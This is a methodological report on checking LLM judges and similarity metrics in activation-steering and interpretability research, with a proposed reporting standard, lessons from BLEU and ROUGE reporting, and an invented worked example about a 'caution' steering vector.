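An LLM judge is usually a better starting point than a similarity score, because the researcher can ask it the question from step 1. But the judge may not apply the researcher's definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, had nine language models label toxic or hateful messages. Adding definitions, examples or optimised prompts corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models had made without them. When given a definition from a different dataset, the models changed their labels, but their stated confidence did not fall. A judge's stated confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it is applying the researcher's definition.

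Newer models may follow definitions better than the ones in this study, which included Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Those models performed better when their own explanation of toxicity resembled the dataset's definition, with a correlation of 0.41 after controlling for the dataset. This suggests that, before choosing a judge, a researcher can quickly screen several models by asking them to define the property in their own words and looking for important differences from the intended meaning.

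Judges may also give high scores for something that merely accompanies the target behaviour. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) steered a model to write requests the way human users do, working from a task description. Raising the steering strength from 0.1 to 0.4 at one layer raised the judge's score from 1.92 to 3.65, but it also raised ROUGE-L precision against the task description from 0.30 to 0.71, because the model increasingly copied the description. At the highest strength, the messages were extremely short and mostly repeated the task, yet the judge gave them its best scores. ROUGE-L was useful here because the researchers used it to detect copying rather than to measure meaning.

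A judge may also favour text from a model like itself. He and colleagues found this bias with perplexity. When they computed it with the smallest GPT-2 model, that model's own text scored better than text from larger versions. *MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering studies often use a single frontier model both to generate and to evaluate outputs. Using a judge from a different model family reduces this risk but doesn't replace human labels.

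Most steering papers that check their judges report one overall figure, and some of these figures are less reassuring than they look. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and a human annotator agreed on whether the model had refused a request in 248 of 250 responses. But the paper measured the steering effect mainly with a separate score from 0 to 10, and its section on judges reports no human check of that score.

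Refusals were also rare on the harmless evaluation prompts. The unsteered Qwen2.5-7B refused about 1% of them, so on such data a judge that never reported a refusal would also agree with people almost every time. The judge and people disagreed only twice, both times about whether a refusal was partial or complete, which suggests that the judge can recognise refusals. A good estimate of its sensitivity would require a sample with more refusals.

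Gao and colleagues report 94% accuracy for their judge on 102 responses labelled by one annotator. They chose the sample partly to include enough responses with each of the judge's three labels, and half of it was corrupted text, which is easy to recognise. Of the 51 responses that the judge classed as coherent, it labelled 46 (90%) correctly.

The published figures also imply that two of the 25 responses labelled "normal" did express the target concept. Such errors could add up at low steering strengths, where "normal" may be by far the most common label. If the judge gave that label to 900 of 1,000 responses and missed the concept at the same rate, it would overlook 72 successes. The real number could be much lower or higher, because the rate is based on only 25 responses.

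The table compares these checks with four others. Three come from *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) and *MetaSteer*. The fourth concerns the judges used by Yang and colleagues, who rely on an earlier check from the steering benchmark AxBench.

| Paper | Human check | Agreement | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
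| Li and Kasneci | 250 responses | 248 of 250 | Accuracy of the score for the steering effect |
| Gao and colleagues | 102 responses, one annotator | 94% | Whether accuracy changes with steering strength |
| *When is Your LLM Steerable?* | 600 steered responses, three annotators | κ = 0.83 | Error rates on unsteered text |
| *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* | 200 pairs of steered and unsteered responses, three annotators | 82% (75–85% by type of reasoning) | Whether the errors favour steered responses |
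| *MetaSteer* | 50 responses, one annotator | ICC ≈ 0.70 | Whether the judge is generally too generous or too strict |
| Yang and colleagues (AxBench) | 30 steered responses for each of five people | *r* = 0.58 | Whether the judge is generally too generous or too strict |

The AxBench judges' ratings correlated with people's at 0.58, about as well as people's ratings correlated with each other (0.57). That supports using the judges to compare averages over many responses, but the correlation is too low to trust individual scores. Correlations are also unaffected by any constant difference between the judge's ratings and people's, as is the type of ICC reported in *MetaSteer*. Such a difference doesn't affect a comparison between two conditions if it is the same in both, but otherwise it creates a false effect.

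High overall agreement can hide the same problem. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of unsteered responses and 89% of steered ones, which gives an overall accuracy of 94% on a sample with equal numbers of each. If all its errors are failures marked as successes, it inflates the success rate by 1 point without steering and by 11 points with it. Steering that doesn't change the true success rate would then appear to raise it by 10 points.

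## What to report

Readers can judge a similarity score only if they know how the researchers computed it and what they compared it with. Papers on translation and summarization often left this out, and later reviews measured the consequences.

### What missing details cost translation and summarization

BLEU has several settings, including the number of reference translations and the rules for splitting text into words (tokenization). *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) scored one system's output in twelve translation directions, changing only how the text was prepared. The gap between the highest and lowest score averaged about 1 point and reached 1.8 for German–English (31.2 and 33.0). Many papers at the time claimed improvements of about that size. Adding a second reference raised the score of the same English–Finnish translations from 22.04 to 25.25.

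Post also tried to find out which settings seven influential papers had used, and could not tell for four of them. In response, Post released SacreBLEU, a program that does its own text preparation and prints a short version string listing every setting, so that two scores with the same string are comparable. The string in Post's example records case-sensitive scoring, the English–German language pair, one reference, exponential smoothing, the WMT 2014 test set, standard tokenization, and the program's version.

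*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020. BLEU appeared in 98.8% of them, and 74.3% used BLEU without any other metric or human evaluation. The share of papers with a significance test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. In nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020, researchers compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers, often without knowing whether the settings matched. In 17.4% of the papers from those two years, they relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, used neither SacreBLEU nor significance tests, and compared systems that used different data.

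In one experiment, Marie and colleagues took the output of a strong Japanese–English system and replaced the last sentence with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because it pools its counts over all the texts. A paired bootstrap test found no significant difference, which makes sense because about 37% of the bootstrap samples would not contain the altered sentence. A steering experiment could produce the same result if one steered answer got stuck in a loop. Reporting output length would reveal the problem, and SacreBLEU already prints a length ratio, but Marie and colleagues found that papers rarely include it.

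Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than 2,000 papers that used ROUGE. Most omitted settings needed to reproduce the scores. Thousands of papers also used unofficial ROUGE programs that compute scores incorrectly. Authors rarely cite their software, so readers usually can't tell which scores are wrong.

Reporting has improved in some ways. Marie and colleagues found that SacreBLEU was far from standard in 2020, but *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes it as the gold standard for published scores. Some conferences also require authors to complete a checklist. The one reproduced in *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026), a paper on decoding text from EEG, includes a question about error bars, confidence intervals and significance tests. But a confidence interval doesn't show how high the floor is, so a score can have a narrow interval and still mean very little.

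### Checklists closer to interpretability

van der Ben and colleagues, who found that scores for feature descriptions depend heavily on the choice of texts, propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five entries:

- the name, size and subject matter of the text collection
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
- the number of independent random draws
- the name and version of the explainer
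- at least one measure of stability.

They also propose a Stability Check, in which researchers repeat the evaluation several times and change one factor, by default the random draw. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation (ICC) is at least 0.5 and the same features tend to rank highest each time. To measure the second condition, researchers take the top *k* features from two runs, *A* and *B*, and compute the Jaccard index:

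$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Dividing *J* by its expected value under random selection gives the lift, which has to be at least 2.

The ICC threshold is much harder to reach than the overlap threshold. When two runs are compared on their top ten of 250 features, the expected *J* is about 0.02. A single shared feature gives a *J* of 1/19, or a lift of about 2.4, so two runs can pass even if they disagree on nine of their ten best features. None of the four metrics that van der Ben and colleagues tested reached an ICC of 0.5 across random draws on either model, and the highest value was 0.349.

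Researchers whose scores fail the ICC test can average over several draws. If the draws are independent, the reliability of an average over *K* draws is

$$\frac{K\cdot\text{ICC}}{1+(K-1)\cdot\text{ICC}}$$

Detection scores for Pythia had an ICC of 0.178, so averaging five draws would raise the reliability to 0.52. Averaging doesn't help with simulation scores, whose ICC was slightly below zero.

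The checklist has no entry for the scorer, although van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of scorer can affect the results. They used one scorer throughout and didn't measure this effect. They also note that passing the Stability Check doesn't make a metric valid. For example, a metric that always rewards the same irrelevant property would pass.

In EEG research, Jo and colleagues called for routine noise baselines in 2024, after finding that models scored about as well on random numbers as on brain recordings. They extended this work in *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025). Shukla, Torres and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI*, list the practices that the follow-up study recommends:

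- Compare scores on EEG with scores on noise of the same dimensions.
- Let the model generate freely, without giving it the correct previous words.
- Report bootstrap tests, confidence intervals and effect sizes for the difference between EEG and noise.
- Keep every test sentence out of the training data.
- Describe how the recordings were processed.
- Claim that a model has learned from EEG only if it significantly outperforms the noise baseline.

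These practices also suit activation verbalizers, although shuffled activations are usually a better floor than noise.

Recommendations alone may not change much. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that EEG-to-text models still generally depend on evaluation with the correct previous words. Even the survey that lists the recommendations includes a table of published results without noise scores, so readers can't tell which systems beat their own noise baseline. The BLEU-1 scores in that table range from 35.91 to 52.38, and one of Jo and colleagues' models scored 39.69 on noise when it received the correct previous words.

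### A proposed standard

The standard below is original to this report and draws on these checklists and the failures found in interpretability experiments. Nobody has tested whether it improves papers. The last column marks the minimum to report for a small study.

| Item | What to report | Failure it catches | Small study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The property under study, as a question people can answer about one text | General similarity used as evidence for a specific claim | Yes |
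| Metric | Program and version, encoder or judge, settings, prompt and reference texts | Scores that nobody can reproduce or compare | Yes |
| Floor and ceiling | The score without the information under study, and the score of texts known to be right | A high score that comes from guessing or style | Floor only, for decoded text |
| Unmodified against unmodified | The similarity of two samples from the original model | Sampling variation mistaken for an effect | Yes, for interventions |
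| Length and fluency | Word counts, repetition and broken texts in each condition | A score that reflects length or damaged text | Yes |
| Human labels | A random sample with hidden conditions, and agreement with the metric in each condition | A metric that makes more errors in one condition | No |
| Paired interval | The difference with a confidence interval, and the unit resampled | A difference due to chance | Yes |
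| Threshold sweep | The result at every reasonable cutoff | A result that depends on one arbitrary cutoff | No |
| Second measure | A measure with different weaknesses | A fault that similar metrics share | No |
| Random outputs | Ten random outputs per condition, and a file with all of them | Faults that none of the scores measure | Yes |

Each item requires a number, a sentence or some text, because readers learn very little from a "yes" in a checklist. Marie and colleagues suggest rating translation papers by the number of "yes" answers to four questions, which cover the choice of metric, significance tests, copied scores and matching data. An interpretability paper could get a "yes" on all four questions without reporting a floor.

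Reporting a floor takes little space. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) amplified eight filters that their method had linked to a class in an image classifier. The classifier switched to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% when they amplified eight random filters. The 76.3% is much easier to interpret with the random-filter result beside it. A metric's settings take more space but can go in an appendix, which is where Chouman and colleagues define BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore.

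Papers that use newer metrics should report more than a version string. An encoder may cut off text after a fixed number of tokens, so the paper should state this limit. A company can withdraw or update the model behind an LLM judge, so researchers should save the judge's replies as well as its name and prompt.

A second metric can contradict a statistically significant result. In the 2020 WMT contest, one Japanese–English system beat another by 1.1 BLEU points, and Marie and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. Their chrF scores were almost equal, with the other system slightly ahead, and people rated it best. A researcher who reported only BLEU and its significance test would have picked the wrong system.

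Random examples are useful because authors tend to choose outputs that illustrate their point. If 20% of steered answers have some fault, ten random answers have an 89% chance of including at least one faulty answer. The chance is only 40% for a fault that affects 5% of answers, so the paper should also include a file with every output. Other researchers can then rescore the texts with a better metric or run significance tests, which they can't do with scores copied from the paper.

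### A completed report

In this invented experiment, a researcher adds a "caution" vector to a model's activations while the model answers 400 questions about medicines. The table compares a full report with a typical one-line result: "Steering strongly changes the model's medical advice (embedding similarity to the original answers: 0.63)."

| Item | One-line result | Full report |
|---|---|---|
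| Claim | Steering "strongly changes" advice | Steering makes the model advise against taking the drug more often. Advice to ask a doctor does not count |
| Metric | Embedding similarity | Cosine similarity with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, first 256 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B also rates advice against the drug from 0 to 10, and 5 or more counts as "yes" (prompt in the appendix) |
| Floor and ceiling | – | Similarity between answers to different questions: 0.31. Ceiling: the unsteered comparison below |
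| Unmodified against unmodified | – | Two unsteered answers: 0.74. Steered and unsteered: 0.63. Control vector of the same length and unsteered: 0.72 |
| Length and fluency | – | Median length: 118 words unsteered, 131 steered. Answers stuck in a loop: 0 and 6 of 400 |
| Human labels | – | 100 answers per condition, two people, κ = 0.84 unsteered and 0.80 steered. The judge agrees with the final labels on 95% of unsteered and 86% of steered answers |
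| Paired interval | – | Fall in similarity: 0.11 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.12). Judge: 17% unsteered, 39% steered. Human labels: 16% and 29%, a rise of 13 points (5 to 21), resampling questions |
| Threshold sweep | – | The judge's difference ranges from 15 to 25 points for cutoffs of 4 to 7. After correction with the human labels, it ranges from 12 to 14 |
| Second measure | – | Answers with a fixed phrase such as "do not take": 9% unsteered, 17% steered |
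| Random outputs | – | Answers to ten random questions in the appendix, all answers in a public file |

A reviewer who sees only the one-line result shouldn't treat it as evidence for or against the claim about the model's advice, because the similarity of 0.63 might be due to sampling, a change in tone or broken text. The reviewer should ask for the unsteered comparison and a direct measure of the advice.

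The full report supports a more modest claim. Steering lowers the similarity by only 0.11 compared with the unsteered pairs. The control vector accounts for 0.02 of that drop, which leaves 0.09 for the caution vector's specific direction. These figures don't measure how often the advice changed.

The human labels do measure this. They also show that the judge wrongly found advice against the drug in 12 of the 71 steered answers that people had labelled "no", but in only 3 of the 84 unsteered answers with that label. Most of those 12 answers recommended asking a doctor. Because of these errors, the judge's labels show a rise of 22 percentage points, when the best estimate is 13.

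The reviewer should accept that this vector makes the model advise against the drug more often, by about 5 to 21 points. The second measure supports the direction of the effect, and the six looping answers are too few to explain it. But 71% of steered answers still don't advise against the drug, so the reviewer should ask the researcher to remove "strongly". The experiment tested only one vector on one model, so it can't support a claim about steering in general.

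### Cost, annotators and exploratory work

The most obvious objection is that the full report takes more work. The one-line result in the example needs 800 answers, 400 steered and 400 unsteered. The full report needs another 400 unsteered answers and 400 with the control vector, which doubles the text to generate. At a minute per label, two people can label 200 answers each in less than seven hours of combined work. The other items use answers the researcher already has. For a small study, the minimum needs only one extra set of outputs, for either the floor or the unmodified comparison, and no human labels.

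Doubling the compute is a serious problem when generation already takes a lot of it, as with long chains of thought. In that case, it is usually better to run half the prompts with the comparison than all of them without it. Halving the number of prompts makes the interval about 40% wider, but without the comparison nobody knows how much of the change is due to sampling.

Many researchers have no annotators, but they can label the texts themselves if a colleague mixes the outputs and hides the conditions. They should then report that they did the labelling. A narrow question also reduces the need for experts. Labellers don't need to be doctors to decide whether an answer advises against a drug, only to decide whether that advice is right.

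Even a few labels can reveal a bad judge. If the judge makes no errors on 50 random answers from one condition, its error rate there is probably below 6% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). If it makes ten errors, the score needs correction, although 50 labels may be too few to correct it precisely.

Leaving out human labels can be risky. *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023) found that automatic metrics in many cases ranked summarization systems in roughly the opposite order from people. A researcher without labels can still test the metric on planted changes, but should claim only what was measured, for example "the judge rated more steered answers as advising against the drug".

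Exploratory results don't need a full report. A researcher who searches 30 layers or thousands of features for an interesting effect can't label outputs for all of them. An automated similarity metric is good enough for choosing what to study further, provided that the paper describes the search as exploratory and states how many settings the researcher tried.

That number matters because the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose steering has the same effect at all 30 layers, and each layer's score has an independent standard error of 0.01. The best layer will score about 0.02, or two standard errors, above the average by chance, and an interval computed for that layer alone would make the difference look real. The researcher should therefore measure the chosen layer again on new prompts and apply the standard to that second result.
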